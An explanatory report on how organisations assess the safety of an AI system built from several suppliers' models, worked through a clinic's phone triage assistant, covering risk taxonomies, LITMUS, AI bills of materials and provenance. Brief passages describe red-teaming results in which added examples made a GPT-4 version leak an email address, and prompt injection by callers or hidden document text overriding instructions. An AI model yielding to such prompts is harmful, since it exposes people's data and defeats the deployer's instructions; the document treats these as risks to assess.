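# How deployers assess the safety of AI systems built from several third-party models

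## Who assesses such systems, and what they need to know

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence did not train the models they use. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Training a capable one takes more data, computing power and expertise than a hospital, a retailer or a city council usually has. So these organisations buy, rent or download models, often several, and combine them into a system for their own purposes. Somebody then has to judge whether that system is safe enough to use.

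The deployer usually assesses the system. A deployer is the organisation that puts an AI system to use, including a system it assembled from models it did not train, though EU law defines the word more narrowly. A supplier is the company or group that trained or published a model the deployer uses. The deployer has to answer for what the system does to patients, customers or job applicants, but suppliers have most of the facts about how the models came to behave as they do, and they may not share them.

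### How organisations come to depend on suppliers

The UK's statistics agency, the ONS, found that about 35% of British businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. Few businesses build their own. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a survey that the UK's science and technology department (DSIT) commissioned in early 2025, found that 71% of firms using AI for language and text had bought external software or a ready-to-use system. Another 9% had paid an outside developer, and 14% had developed or adapted software in-house. Firms said they didn't build their own because of cost and a lack of expertise.

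*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) covers American hospitals that use AI to predict things like readmission or a missed appointment. In 2024, 80% of these hospitals had models from the vendor of their patient-records system, 52% had models from other third parties, and 50% had built some themselves. The shares add up to far more than 100%, so many hospitals must use models from more than one source.

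Deployers that pick and combine models themselves have a harder assessment to make than firms that buy a finished product and leave the choice of models to the vendor. The best evidence on these deployers comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams running AI agents, systems in which a language model works through a task in several steps using other software, and surveyed the builders of 86 more. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed-source models, and 14 used models off the shelf with no further training. Of the 22 surveyed systems for which builders gave a number, 59% combined more than one model. Some teams sent easy subtasks to a cheaper model, some needed speech software alongside a language model, and others kept an old model running beside its replacement because the upgrade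 had broken their workflow. These proportions are a rough guide at best, because the samples are small and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts.

Deployers can also download models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) uses a snapshot of Hugging Face, a public website where people share models. The snapshot contained nearly 3 million model records, but only about 98,000 had more than 100 downloads. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) lists shorter development, cheaper infrastructure and much lower energy use as benefits of reusing models. It lists as a drawback a growing dependence on a few providers, whose models customers may find hard to replace or inspect.

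*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes how the people who know a model are no longer the people who know its use. Developers used to make a model for one problem, such as whether to approve a loan, from data they had gathered for that problem, so they knew both. A general-purpose model has many uses. Its supplier knows how the model was made but has never heard the clinic's callers, while the clinic knows its callers but has never seen the training data.

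The deployer still bears the consequences. *Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney and colleagues, 2024) lists legal, financial and reputational damage as the risks an organisation runs when it governs its AI badly, and a patient who gets dangerous advice over the phone will complain to the clinic, whoever trained the model. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) spreads responsibility across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and says that none of them can ensure safety alone. Suppliers therefore seem to have good reason to hand over evidence, but the deployer remains responsible because it alone chose what to use the models for.

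### A telephone triage line with four suppliers

Daly and colleagues work through the case of a medical chatbot that assesses symptoms and gives advice. This section uses a spoken version as a running example. Suppose a clinic receives more calls each morning than its staff can answer. It wants an assistant to ask callers about their symptoms and decide whether each caller should call an ambulance, come in that day, book a routine appointment, or look after themselves at home. The clinic builds the assistant from four models, each from a different supplier.

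When a patient speaks, a speech recogniser turns the sound into text. A retrieval model converts that text into a list of numbers, compares the list with those computed in advance for every passage of the clinic's triage protocols, and returns the best matches. A general language model then receives the patient's words, the retrieved passages and standing instructions that the clinic wrote, and drafts the next question or a recommendation. (This arrangement, in which a model draws on outside documents while it is running, is usually called retrieval-augmented generation.) Before the patient hears anything, a guard model classifies the draft as acceptable or not. The clinic's phone system plays an acceptable draft using the voice software that already announces the opening hours; otherwise, the call goes to a nurse.

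Each of the four is a component model, and the AI system is the whole arrangement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as one or more models integrated with other components to support practical use. The clinic's other components include the protocols, the standing instructions, the phone software, and the rule that sends a failed draft to a nurse. None of these came from a model supplier, and any of them could cause harm.

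The guard model is a guardrail, a filter or check that screens inputs or outputs while the system runs. A guardrail can be as simple as a list of forbidden words. This one is a trained model, so it will sometimes block good advice and pass bad advice, and the clinic has to assess it along with the system's other models.

### What the clinic can and cannot inspect

How much a deployer can find out about a model depends first on how it obtains the model. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's output for any input. Some suppliers let anyone download this file, in which case the weights are called open. Other suppliers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets the customer's software send inputs and receive outputs. The clinic has downloaded three of its models and pays for API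 access to the fourth.

| Component | Access | What the clinic can inspect | What it cannot inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | Open weights, on the clinic's own server | The file, the licence, the supplier's documents, and the transcript of any recording the clinic cares to try | The training recordings, and so whose accents and which medical words they covered, beyond the supplier's summary |
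| Retrieval model | Open weights; its supplier made it by further training another group's model | The file, the documents, the name of the original model, and the passages that come back for any query | Whether the stated ancestry is complete, and the data behind the original model |
| General language model | API | The output for any input, the supplier's published documents, and the contract | The weights, the training data, any filters or instructions the supplier adds, and changes the supplier does not announce |
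| Guard model | Open weights, on the clinic's own server | The file, the published list of harm categories, and the verdict on any test message | The labelled examples that fixed the line between harmful and harmless |

The last column has an entry in every row. A model with open weights does not necessarily come with its training data, and nobody can identify the documents that shaped it by reading the millions or billions of numbers in its weights. Holding the file does let the clinic freeze the version it tested, repeat a test as often as it likes, and keep recordings of patients on its own premises. But anybody can alter an open model and republish it, a risk that API customers mostly avoid. Erfan and colleagues cite earlier work that found malicious files in public model repositories.

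The clinic depends much more on contracts for the language model. Pan and colleagues found that 69% of surveyed agents retrieve confidential data. The teams they interviewed, one of which handles medical records, protect this data through contracts that forbid the model provider to train on it. Such a contract is worth having, since it gives the clinic a promise and a remedy if the provider breaks it, but it doesn't let the clinic see what happens to the data.

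Two kinds of published evidence help fill the gaps. A model card is the supplier's own description of a model's purpose, training data, test results, intended use and known limits. A related document, the AI bill of materials (AIBOM), lists the origins, datasets and licences of a model or system in a form that software can process. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might make a thousand requests for dangerous information and count how many the model refuses. Because everyone runs the same inputs, a deployer can compare models it has never tried. Piorkowski and colleagues note that the information available about an acquired model is often just the provider's documentation and public benchmark results, and that in the worst case the facts a deployer needs are unavailable.

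### Behaviour and making

Daly and colleagues count both what a model does and how its builders made it as part of its safety. The first includes whether a caller can coax somebody's personal data out of the language model, and the second includes whether the supplier had a licence for the text it trained on. People often use "safe" for both, but an assessment that confuses them quickly goes wrong, because the answers come from different sources.

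The clinic can test how a model behaves, even through an API, by playing it recordings of worried callers and checking the output. To find out how the model was made, the clinic needs records that the supplier holds. The exception is any further training the clinic does itself (fine-tuning), where it picks the data and can examine every line.

Testing can partly make up for missing records. When a supplier keeps its training data secret, Piorkowski and colleagues explain, the deployer has to prompt the model many times and look for traces of bias or falsehood in the outputs. If the clinic's testers get the language model to produce a real stranger's address and medical history, they have strong evidence that such data was in the training set, but a thousand failed attempts would not show that it was absent. Prompting also cannot establish whether the supplier held a licence for the data.

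Records of training data are no substitute for tests. A supplier could have paid for every sentence it used and still deliver a model that tells a caller with chest pain to rest. Besides helping with legal questions, records can help testers decide where to look. If the speech recogniser's card describes its training recordings as mostly audiobooks, the clinic should start by testing it with elderly callers on bad phone lines rather than with clear studio speech.

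The clinic has to judge a model's behaviour afresh for its own purpose, because a speech recogniser that gets one word in twenty wrong may be fine for searching old radio programmes but unacceptable for the names of medicines. The history of a given version stays the same whatever the use, so the clinic can reuse what it has learned about that history in its next project, provided it checks that the licence permits the new use.

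### Who does the work, and in what order

Several people or groups within a deployer usually share the work of assessment. Chang and colleagues asked hospitals who was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and 74% named more than one body or group. The most common answer was a dedicated committee or task force (66%), followed by heads of departments (60%). IT staff were the least common of the groups listed (41%). Sharing the work makes some sense, since the person who can read a benchmark table is seldom the one who knows what a stroke sounds like over the phone.

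The evaluation may not be thorough. In the same survey, 82% of the hospitals using predictive AI reported checking at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, but only 57% checked all or most of them for bias. Larger hospitals and those belonging to a chain were more likely to evaluate models locally. The figures are self-reported, about half of the invited hospitals replied, and predictive scores are easier to check than free conversation. A small clinic with a conversational assistant is probably less equipped to assess it than the figures suggest. Its assessors might be the practice manager, a senior nurse and an IT contractor who works there one day a week.

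Deployers assess a system in roughly the following steps. They describe the intended use, including the specific problem, the people it concerns and the circumstances, and list the risks that matter for that use. They trace where each component model came from, collect its documents, read the available test results and choose between candidate models. They then test the assembled system, add measures against the risks they have found, and decide whether they can accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after those measures. After launch, they monitor the system. Software can do parts of this work. For example, the Usage Governance Advisor, a prototype from IBM Research, covers several of the steps.

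In practice, the clinic may not follow these steps in order. It may go back and choose another language model after a bad result in the whole-system test, or after an upgrade it did not request. Pan and colleagues found that prompts and tests become tied to how a particular model behaves, so a newer and more capable version can break a system that worked. The clinic can keep its three downloaded models unchanged, but the language model's supplier decides how long the tested version stays available.

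## From the intended use to a list of relevant risks

The clinic has to write down what its triage line is for before it can identify what might go wrong. It can do much of this before choosing any models. Catalogues of AI risks contain hundreds of entries, most of which have little to do with phone triage, so the clinic also needs a way to select the relevant ones.

### One model, two uses

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they make statements that are false or have no basis in their source text. Piorkowski and colleagues point out that occasional hallucination in summaries may be a low risk for somebody who wants the gist of a film review and a high risk for somebody who needs to know what a legal contract contains. Even if the model is no worse at summarising contracts than reviews, the contract's reader has far more to lose by believing a false summary. In a creative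 brainstorm, hallucination may not matter at all.

The clinic could also use its language model to draft a newsletter. If the model made up an opening time, the practice manager would probably catch it, and at worst a few patients would arrive when the clinic was closed. On the triage line, the model could make up a reassuring sentence that appears nowhere in the protocols, and the caller would hear it seconds later without a clinician checking it first.

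A vague description of the use makes such differences hard to see. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of AI risks from IBM, lists "incomplete usage definition" as a risk. *Atlas of AI Risks* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2024), written to explain the risks of facial recognition to the public, provides a workable template. It describes each use by its purpose, the technical capability behind it, the organisation that runs the system, the people it affects, and the domain. The clinic might write that it runs a system in primary care that interprets spoken symptoms and matches them to protocols, to direct callers to the right level of care. The people affected are the callers and anyone they are calling for, such as a child.

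### Where risks come from

Piorkowski and colleagues look for risks in six parts of an AI solution, which they call entities:

- The use case is the broad domain, such as hiring or law enforcement. Rules often apply at this level, including the high-risk classes in EU law.
- The use is the specific problem to solve, such as analysing videos of job interviews.
- The context is the circumstances, including who works with the model, who receives its output and where that output goes.
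- The data are whatever somebody used to train or fine-tune the model.
- The model is the trained model itself.
- The prompt is the input that shapes the model's behaviour, both the user's words and the deployer's standing instructions.

On the triage line, the context includes callers who may be frightened, in pain or hard of hearing. The language model's prompt includes the speech recogniser's transcript of their words, including any errors. The scheme assumes a single model, so the clinic has to go through the model and data entries once for each of the four models.

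The researchers use this division to derive four requirements for a method for identifying risks. The method should cover every entity, since an assessor who examines only the model will miss the risks that come from the callers. The intended use should determine which risks are relevant. The method should link each risk to the entities that contribute to it and to the project stage at which somebody knows enough to spot it. It should also make sense to people who know little about AI risks, because nobody in an ordinary organisation knows all of those risks.

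The researchers sketch a method that meets these requirements, using three questionnaires. Whoever proposes the project answers the first, which covers the problem, the users, the people affected and whether malicious outsiders could send input and see the output. Once the organisation has picked a model, a data scientist answers the second from the model's documents. The third covers whether the model's terms permit the use. To write the questions, the researchers chose five risks and asked five specialists what conditions might lead to each. Their answers yielded fourteen conditions. For example, hallucination might arise when people outside the project write some of the model's input.

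The questionnaires produce "potential risks", which a person then has to review. If the documents have no information on whether anyone checked the training data for abusive content, and there are no benchmark results, Piorkowski and colleagues would flag abusive output as a potential risk, though they leave that choice to the organisation. They illustrate the method with an imaginary chatbot for a visitor centre and report no trial on a real project. They leave out risks that don't belong to any part of the system, such as effects on jobs.

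Separating the model's risks from those of its use and context can save expensive testing later. A tendency to hallucinate or produce abusive text belongs to the model, so an organisation that reuses the model in a second project already knows about these weaknesses but has to examine the new use and context. Fine-tuning or a guardrail may make a known weakness more or less important, but the earlier finding is still a useful starting point.

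How often a model produces unsafe output also depends on how hard someone tries to get it. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) gives an example from published benchmark results for an early version of GPT-4. Testers put a person's email address into the model's input and then tried to make the model reveal it. The model never did when they simply asked, but it revealed the address in 51% of trials after they added one example of such a disclosure to the input, and in 84% after they added three. A clinic that had recorded from the first test that the model "does not leak addresses" would have been badly misled. It can reuse a result safely only if it also records the model version and the test conditions.

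### The main taxonomies

A risk taxonomy is an organised list of the kinds of harm AI systems can cause. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. The table compares five lists that a deployer is likely to come across. NIST is the US standards agency, OWASP is a non-profit that works on software security, and Eticas is an auditing firm. The last column shows the entry in each list that best covers a model making a false statement.

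| Taxonomy | Size | Organised by | Closest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | 73 risks, plus a category for agents | Where the risk originates | Hallucination |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 1,725 risks in 7 domains and 24 subdomains | Kind of harm and, separately, cause | False or misleading information |
| NIST generative AI profile | 12 risk areas | Kind of harm | Confabulation |
| OWASP Top 10 for language model applications | 10 risks | Security priority | Overreliance (version 1.1) |
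| Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy | 70 subcategories in 10 categories | Kind of harm, split so that one test method fits each entry | Output integrity and robustness |

A longer list does not necessarily cover more risks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that the MIT repository keeps equivalent entries from different sources separate. It also lists "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and a lack of diversity among developers side by side, although the first can lead to the second and the third may contribute to both. A clinic that copied all three into its register would count one problem three times. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced about 200 new risk categories from nine more frameworks.

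How the risks are organised matters more in practice. IBM's atlas groups them by whether they arise in the training data, while the model runs, or in its output, and has a further category for non-technical matters such as governance. The later version of *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) adds the category for agents. IBM's arrangement suits someone who wants to know whom to ask, since questions about training data go to the supplier while the clinic can test outputs itself. The MIT domains probably suit a nurse better, because they are based on what happens to people. The MIT repository's second classification records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment.

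Eticas designed its taxonomy for auditors. The firm splits a risk into two entries if assessing it would take two different methods, and merges risks that auditors would always test together. It also separates each risk from its mechanisms, the ways the risk can appear. For instance, worse outcomes for a protected group are a risk, and poorer service quality for that group is one of its mechanisms. This is a sensible basis for planning tests, but the firm publishes only 32 of the 70 subcategories, and it discloses mechanisms and scoring thresholds only in worked examples.

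### How the taxonomies link up

A supplier may report its tests under NIST's headings while the clinic's register follows IBM's, so somebody has to work out which entries correspond. IBM's open-source toolkit, Risk Atlas Nexus, stores several taxonomies and the links between them. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* shows it loading 556 risks in November 2025.

The links vary in strength. An exact match joins two entries that are interchangeable for almost any purpose, and a close match joins two that are interchangeable for some purposes. A broad match means that the other taxonomy's entry covers more, and a narrow match means that it covers less. A related match means only that the two entries are connected in some way. Galdon Clavell and colleagues list their entry on worse outcomes for protected groups as a close match to two MIT subdomains, one on discrimination and one on unequal performance.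 They list it as a broad match to NIST's "harmful bias and homogenization", which also covers other risks.

People make these links by judgement, and some are questionable. An earlier version of the Eticas taxonomy treated leaks of personal information as an exact match for the MIT subdomain on privacy. But the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines that subdomain to also include guessing private facts about a person and losing confidential intellectual property. A supplier could test thoroughly for leaks without checking for either of these.

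Weaker links between risks in different frameworks are easier to misuse. Bagehorn and colleagues list NIST's "confabulation" and OWASP's "overreliance" as risks related to hallucination. Confabulation is another word for hallucination, but overreliance means trusting a model too much. A clinic that ticked off overreliance because its model seldom hallucinates would not have checked how readily callers believe its phone assistant. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) warns that such mappings can fail unnoticed where frameworks differ in legal status, whom they govern or what they treat as a risk.

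A second taxonomy is still a good way to find gaps in the first. When Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their list with NIST's twelve areas, they found that it covered seven directly, four partially and intellectual property not at all. They left that gap open and advise users to cover it with another framework, which is more helpful than forcing a match.

### Asking people, or a language model, for a shortlist

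No taxonomy specifies which of its entries apply to the clinic's telephone line, and people who are asked to list the risks tend to think of the same ones. Bogucka and colleagues asked 40 Americans with an interest in technology to argue for or against uses of facial recognition. They came up with 18 realistic risks, mostly effects on society, and hardly mentioned technical failures or the ways people interact with such systems.

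The researchers then had a language model propose 138 uses and list the risks of each. Raters judged 93% of those risks correct but often disagreed about which to reject. The statistical agreement between them was only 25%, a level the researchers call fair. A language model can evidently help a clinic think of more risks, but it is much less clear whether it can leave out the irrelevant ones.

*Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit of the same name that automates this step for any taxonomy it holds. The deployer enters a description of the use, and the toolkit estimates which risks apply and suggests possible measures against them. Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees the Risk?*, ran the toolkit on a medical assistant that decides whether someone needs surgery. They had a language model name nine groups with a stake in the assistant, including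 surgeons, nurses, patients and relatives, and wrote a version of the description for each. They also reworded each version six ways without changing its meaning, and counted a risk for a group only if the toolkit found it under every wording that produced any risks at all.

Across all groups and wordings, the toolkit listed 47 risks, and the groups differed on 10 of them, about 21%. For a fraud detector they differed on 20 of 30 risks, and for a self-driving vehicle on 14 of 25. The medical figure may make agreement look stronger than it was, because the strict rule turned most labels into "not a risk", and two groups that both drop a risk under that rule count as agreeing. The experiment involved no actual surgeons or patients, but it shows that the list can change when somebody merely rephrases the description or describes the system from a patient's side instead of a surgeon's. Patients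 and relatives were among the groups with the largest share of risks, so the clinic would do well to ask real patients and relatives.

### Checking a risk against published evidence

A language model can shortlist risks, but it doesn't give dependable reasons for its choices. *LITMUS*, a paper from IBM Research (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026), proposes supplying them by treating each risk as a claim to check against published sources. The method builds on FactReasoner, an earlier fact-checking tool.

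LITMUS combines a description of a use with a risk from a taxonomy to form the claim that the risk is present in that use. In the paper's example, the use is a speech-command system in a car and the risk is unfair discrimination. A language model splits the claim into smaller ones, called atoms, each about one part of the use. The two atoms in the example are that discrimination is a risk in the speech-command function and that it is a risk in the language understanding behind that function. The software then searches the web for material on each atom and judges whether each source supports it, contradicts it or does neither.

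A probabilistic model uses these judgements to estimate how likely each atom is to be true. An atom counts as supported if it is more likely true than false. The claim's score is the share of its atoms that are supported, and LITMUS accepts the risk as relevant if the score is above 0.5. Both atoms in the car example were supported, for a score of 1. If only one had been supported, the score would have been exactly 0.5 and LITMUS would have rejected the risk. Each check took two to three minutes on a laptop, so the clinic could check all 24 MIT subdomains in about an hour.

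To test the method on cases with known answers, the researchers took 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and had a language model rewrite each one as a neutral description of a system that had not yet gone wrong. The right answer was the risk that had materialised. No database records risks that do not apply, so they had ChatGPT invent 120 pairs of a risk and an unrelated use, such as environmental harm from an offline spell-checker. They ran every pair twice, once with the claim that the risk applies and once with the claim that it doesn't. They compared LITMUS with GPT-OSS-120B, a general language model working without the search. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of flagged risks that were real with the share of real risks that were flagged.

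| Wording of the claim | System | Real risks missed (of 200) | False alarms (of 120) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is a risk" | GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 32 | 0.92 |
| "is a risk" | LITMUS | 4 | 33 | 0.91 |
| "is not a risk" | GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 55 | 0.87 |
| "is not a risk" | LITMUS | 23 | 11 | 0.91 |

With the natural wording, searching did not improve accuracy. With the negative wording, LITMUS raised 11 false alarms, against 55 for the plain model. LITMUS seems sensitive to how a claim is phrased, although Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that it is not. Its F1 stayed at 0.91, but its missed risks rose from 4 with the natural wording to 23 with the negative wording, while its false alarms fell from 33 to 11. At least 41 of its 320 verdicts must therefore have changed, compared with at least 24 for the plain model. For a triage line, 23 missed risks are worse than 55 false alarms, which take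 a reviewer an afternoon to check.

LITMUS does have a clear advantage in its sources. The researchers checked 75 of the plain model's references. Only a third had the title of a real publication, and fewer than one in five had the author, year, venue and link all correct. LITMUS returns pages that its search has found, including some that contradict the claim, and a reviewer can open them. However, they may not be very relevant. Of the 14 sources in the car example, several concern driverless cars and one is a general article about AI bias. Only one, on how speech recognition treats some groups of speakers, clearly addresses the problem.

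Three experts also reviewed 50 of the method's intermediate results. They judged whether each atom fitted the described use, whether the source was relevant to it, and whether LITMUS had correctly labelled the source as supporting or contradicting. The experts reached a majority view in 146 cases, and LITMUS matched it in 129 of them (88%). They agreed with one another 72% of the time on average, but only 62% on the label. The experts were not asked whether the risk was important enough for a deployer to act on. The researchers accept that well-informed people can reasonably disagree about that, since the answer depends partly on which harms they care about, and leave the decision to human reviewers.

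### When LITMUS finds no risk

One of the failures involved the property company Zillow, which closed its home-buying division after its software predicted prices inaccurately. LITMUS received a neutral description of a house-price model and the risk "lack of capability or robustness". It found articles about models that predict prices very accurately and rejected the risk. But the accuracy of some models is weak evidence about the one a company is about to use. The clinic could easily get the same result, because many papers report accurate speech recognition.

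Missing evidence causes a similar problem. FactReasoner distinguishes atoms that the sources contradict from atoms they leave undecided, but LITMUS counts both as evidence against the risk. A risk that nobody has written about therefore gets the same result as one that researchers have investigated and ruled out. Tirupathi and colleagues advise users to treat such results as gaps in the evidence, and note that little has been written about risks from interactions among several AI systems. The questionnaires of Piorkowski and colleagues instead keep a risk on the list when its assessment is missing, which is the better default for a system that gives medical advice.

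The test cases probably also make the method look better than it is. Real incidents recorded in a database have usually been in the news, so a web search will probably find something about them or similar incidents. The invented cases are often obvious, and their descriptions contain phrases such as "fixed dictionary" that practically rule the risk out. A deployer's difficult cases fall between these extremes. The clinic can use LITMUS to collect reading on risks it already suspects, but it shouldn't drop a risk from its list because LITMUS found no support for it.

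### A first list for the triage line

The clinic might start its list with the MIT subdomains, add more specific entries from IBM's atlas, and keep any risk if somebody can describe how it would harm a caller or force the project to stop. The list below is not ranked, since severity ratings come later.

| Risk | What could happen | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete advice | The assistant recommends home care without asking about a symptom that would have changed the answer | Language model, standing instructions |
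| False or misleading information | The caller hears advice that the protocols do not contain | Language model, retrieval model |
| Unequal performance across groups | The system misunderstands callers with certain accents or speech difficulties more often than others | Speech recogniser |
| Lack of robustness | Noise on the line garbles a symptom, and the assistant consults the wrong protocol | Speech recogniser, retrieval model |
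| Over- or under-reliance | A caller gets worse but sticks to the advice, or ignores advice to call an ambulance | Context, wording of the advice |
| Loss of privacy | Health details reach people who should not have them | Supplier contract, call records |
| Prompt injection | A caller's words, or text hidden in a document, override the clinic's instructions | Prompt, guard model |
| Restrictions on model use | A supplier's terms forbid medical advice, and the clinic has to replace the model | Licences and contracts |

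Some of these risks are more serious on a triage line than their general definitions suggest. Slurred speech is a common sign of stroke, so the callers whose speech the recogniser transcribes least accurately may include those who most need an ambulance. Prompt injection stays on the list because anyone can call the number and hear the reply, which is the condition Piorkowski and colleagues' specialists set for flagging it.

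The clinic's staff should add to the list. A nurse might point out that if the guard model blocks too many drafts, calls will pile up on the nurses' line, and someone with an emergency will wait behind twenty people with colds. This risk is hard to find in any of the taxonomies because it depends on how this clinic handles blocked drafts.

The clinic can drop other entries, such as student plagiarism or weapons development. Bagehorn and colleagues suggest documenting the risks an organisation considers inapplicable, and a line of explanation for each is enough. If the clinic later lets the assistant book appointments or renew prescriptions, it will have to review those explanations, since some may no longer hold.

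## Where each component model came from

Some risks on the clinic's list, such as poor recognition of certain accents or a licence that forbids medical advice, depend on how suppliers made and licensed their models. To check these risks, the clinic needs each model's provenance, the record of where it came from. Provenance covers the model's exact identity and version, the base model its supplier started from (if there was one), the training data and the licence. It also covers file integrity, meaning that the clinic's copy is the one the supplier published.

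The retrieval model is a derivative of another group's model, meaning a version made from it by further training, merging or compression. The clinic therefore needs to ask two suppliers about data and read two licences.

### What an AIBOM records

Software firms keep bills of materials that list the packages inside a program. When someone finds a security flaw in a package, the firm can look up which of its products contain it. An AIBOM extends the list to models, datasets and training settings. The clinic's entry for the retrieval model might look like this, with invented names and values:

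| Field | Entry | How the clinic could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | protocol-retriever 2.1 | Look up the version in the supplier's repository |
| File hash | 7c1e…b094 | Compute the hash of the downloaded file and compare |
| Base model | general-retriever 1.0, from another group | Compare the weights of the two models |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Read it, along with the base model's licence |
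| Training data | Health questions paired with answers, source not given | Ask the supplier |
| Limitations | English only | Try queries in other languages |
| Number format | 16-bit | Inspect the file |
| Safety-risk assessment | Blank | Ask the supplier |

A hash is a short string that software computes from a file's contents. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash, so a match shows that the clinic has the file the entry describes, but not whether the model is any good.

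Two formats for such records, CycloneDX and SPDX, are widely used, and both began as formats for ordinary software. The CycloneDX files that Erfan and colleagues studied list the model as a component, with its licence, documentation and links. SPDX 3.0 has an AI profile that describes components and the relationships between them. The retrieval model, its base model and its dataset could each have an entry, with links to show which came from which. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extends CycloneDX with fields for the model file's hash, the training data's source and access conditions, and the settings under which the model runs.

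### How much suppliers disclose

Erfan and colleagues measured how complete an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) can be when it is built from public information. They used an OWASP tool that gathers what it can from a model's Hugging Face page and writes a CycloneDX file. They ran it only on the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, because less popular models show little sign of reuse and including them would have taken far longer. The tool also scores each file for completeness out of 100. The mean score was 54.31, and the highest was 68.7.

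Even that score is generous. Every file received 20 points for fields such as the format's name and a serial number, which say nothing about how anyone made the model. The fields that a deployer would care about were much emptier:

| Field | Share of the 97,940 files that had it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
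| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Ethical considerations | 0% |

The zeros are hard to believe. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) cites a study of 61,665 model cards, 16.8% of which had an ethics section. The OWASP tool found none in a larger collection, so it probably misses them. Erfan and colleagues accept that the tool's limits may affect which fields appear. A clinic that sees a blank field in a generated AIBOM should therefore check the model's page before concluding that the supplier disclosed nothing.

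A filled-in field can also mislead. Nearly every file had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. The top-scoring files included many compressed copies of well-known models, and a good score for a copy is not evidence that anyone tested that copy.

Deployers may be able to screen candidates quickly by checking whether each model has a research paper and a list of datasets. In the study, 49% of models with both had documented limitations, compared with 7% of models with neither.

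### Following the links

Much of the missing information is in documents that the model's page links to. The research paper for OLMo 2, an open language model, gives the model's energy consumption as 131 megawatt-hours. The OWASP tool found the paper but reported the energy consumption as missing. Xu and colleagues applied ES-Trace, a method for following such links, to 26 models that write code. They used 77 documents and 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, which range from licensing to the pay of the people who label data. For each document and aspect, a language model answered five yes-or-no questions, from whether the document mentions the aspect to whether it provides something a reader could verify. The score is the number of consecutive yeses.

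Model cards alone scored 1.77 out of 5 on average. Adding the linked documents raised the mean to 2.82. Most of the gain came from documents that the supplier had listed in the page's structured data, where software can easily find them. Pay and working conditions remained almost undocumented. The scores measure how much suppliers disclose, so a supplier that paid very low wages could still score 5 on pay by publishing them.

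Links can also lead to evidence about the wrong model. The page for the largest StarCoder2 model links to a paper that reports carbon emissions only for the two smaller models. The pages for two Qwen models link to code repositories that their owner has since renamed and that now describe a later generation. Because two generations of StarCoder share a page, the method attributed licensing evidence about the second generation's training data to the first. The clinic should check that each document names the version it has downloaded.

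For a derivative model, the deployer also has to trace the models it was built from. Six of the models that Xu and colleagues studied had instruction training (further training to follow users' requests) and listed their datasets, but five of the six listed only the data from later stages of training. By following the links to base models, they found the original training data for four of the five. The fifth model's page listed the model as its own base.

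Licences raise the same problem, because a model can carry a clear licence while its base model or dataset has none. Xu and colleagues cite a study that traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application and found that 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. The figure of 73% for models with a licence therefore understates the problem for someone who wants to use a model.

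### Signed records and unsafe files

A supplier can fill in every field of an AIBOM and still be wrong or dishonest. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that runs the training and produces the record itself. A developer submits a dataset, a starting model and settings, but cannot run other code on the platform's machines. The platform records the inputs, hashes every input and output, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the platform issued the record and that nobody has altered it since. They can also recompute the hashes to check the files against the record. Producing a record took about 0.4 seconds for training runs lasting between 13 seconds and four minutes.

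The signature proves that this model came from a training run on these files, if the platform is honest and nobody has stolen its key. It does not prove that the data were good, and the researchers acknowledge that a biased or deliberately poisoned dataset in a valid format would pass. If the developer starts from someone else's model, the record identifies that model's file but not how it was made. Linking several records into a full chain is future work.

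The prototype handles only simple prediction tasks on images and tables, so none of the clinic's suppliers could use it yet. Its restrictions would also deter many of them, since developers who train large models usually write their own training code. Other projects use secure processors to observe training, which could eventually give developers more freedom but ties them to particular hardware. For now, the clinic will mostly have to rely on what suppliers declare.

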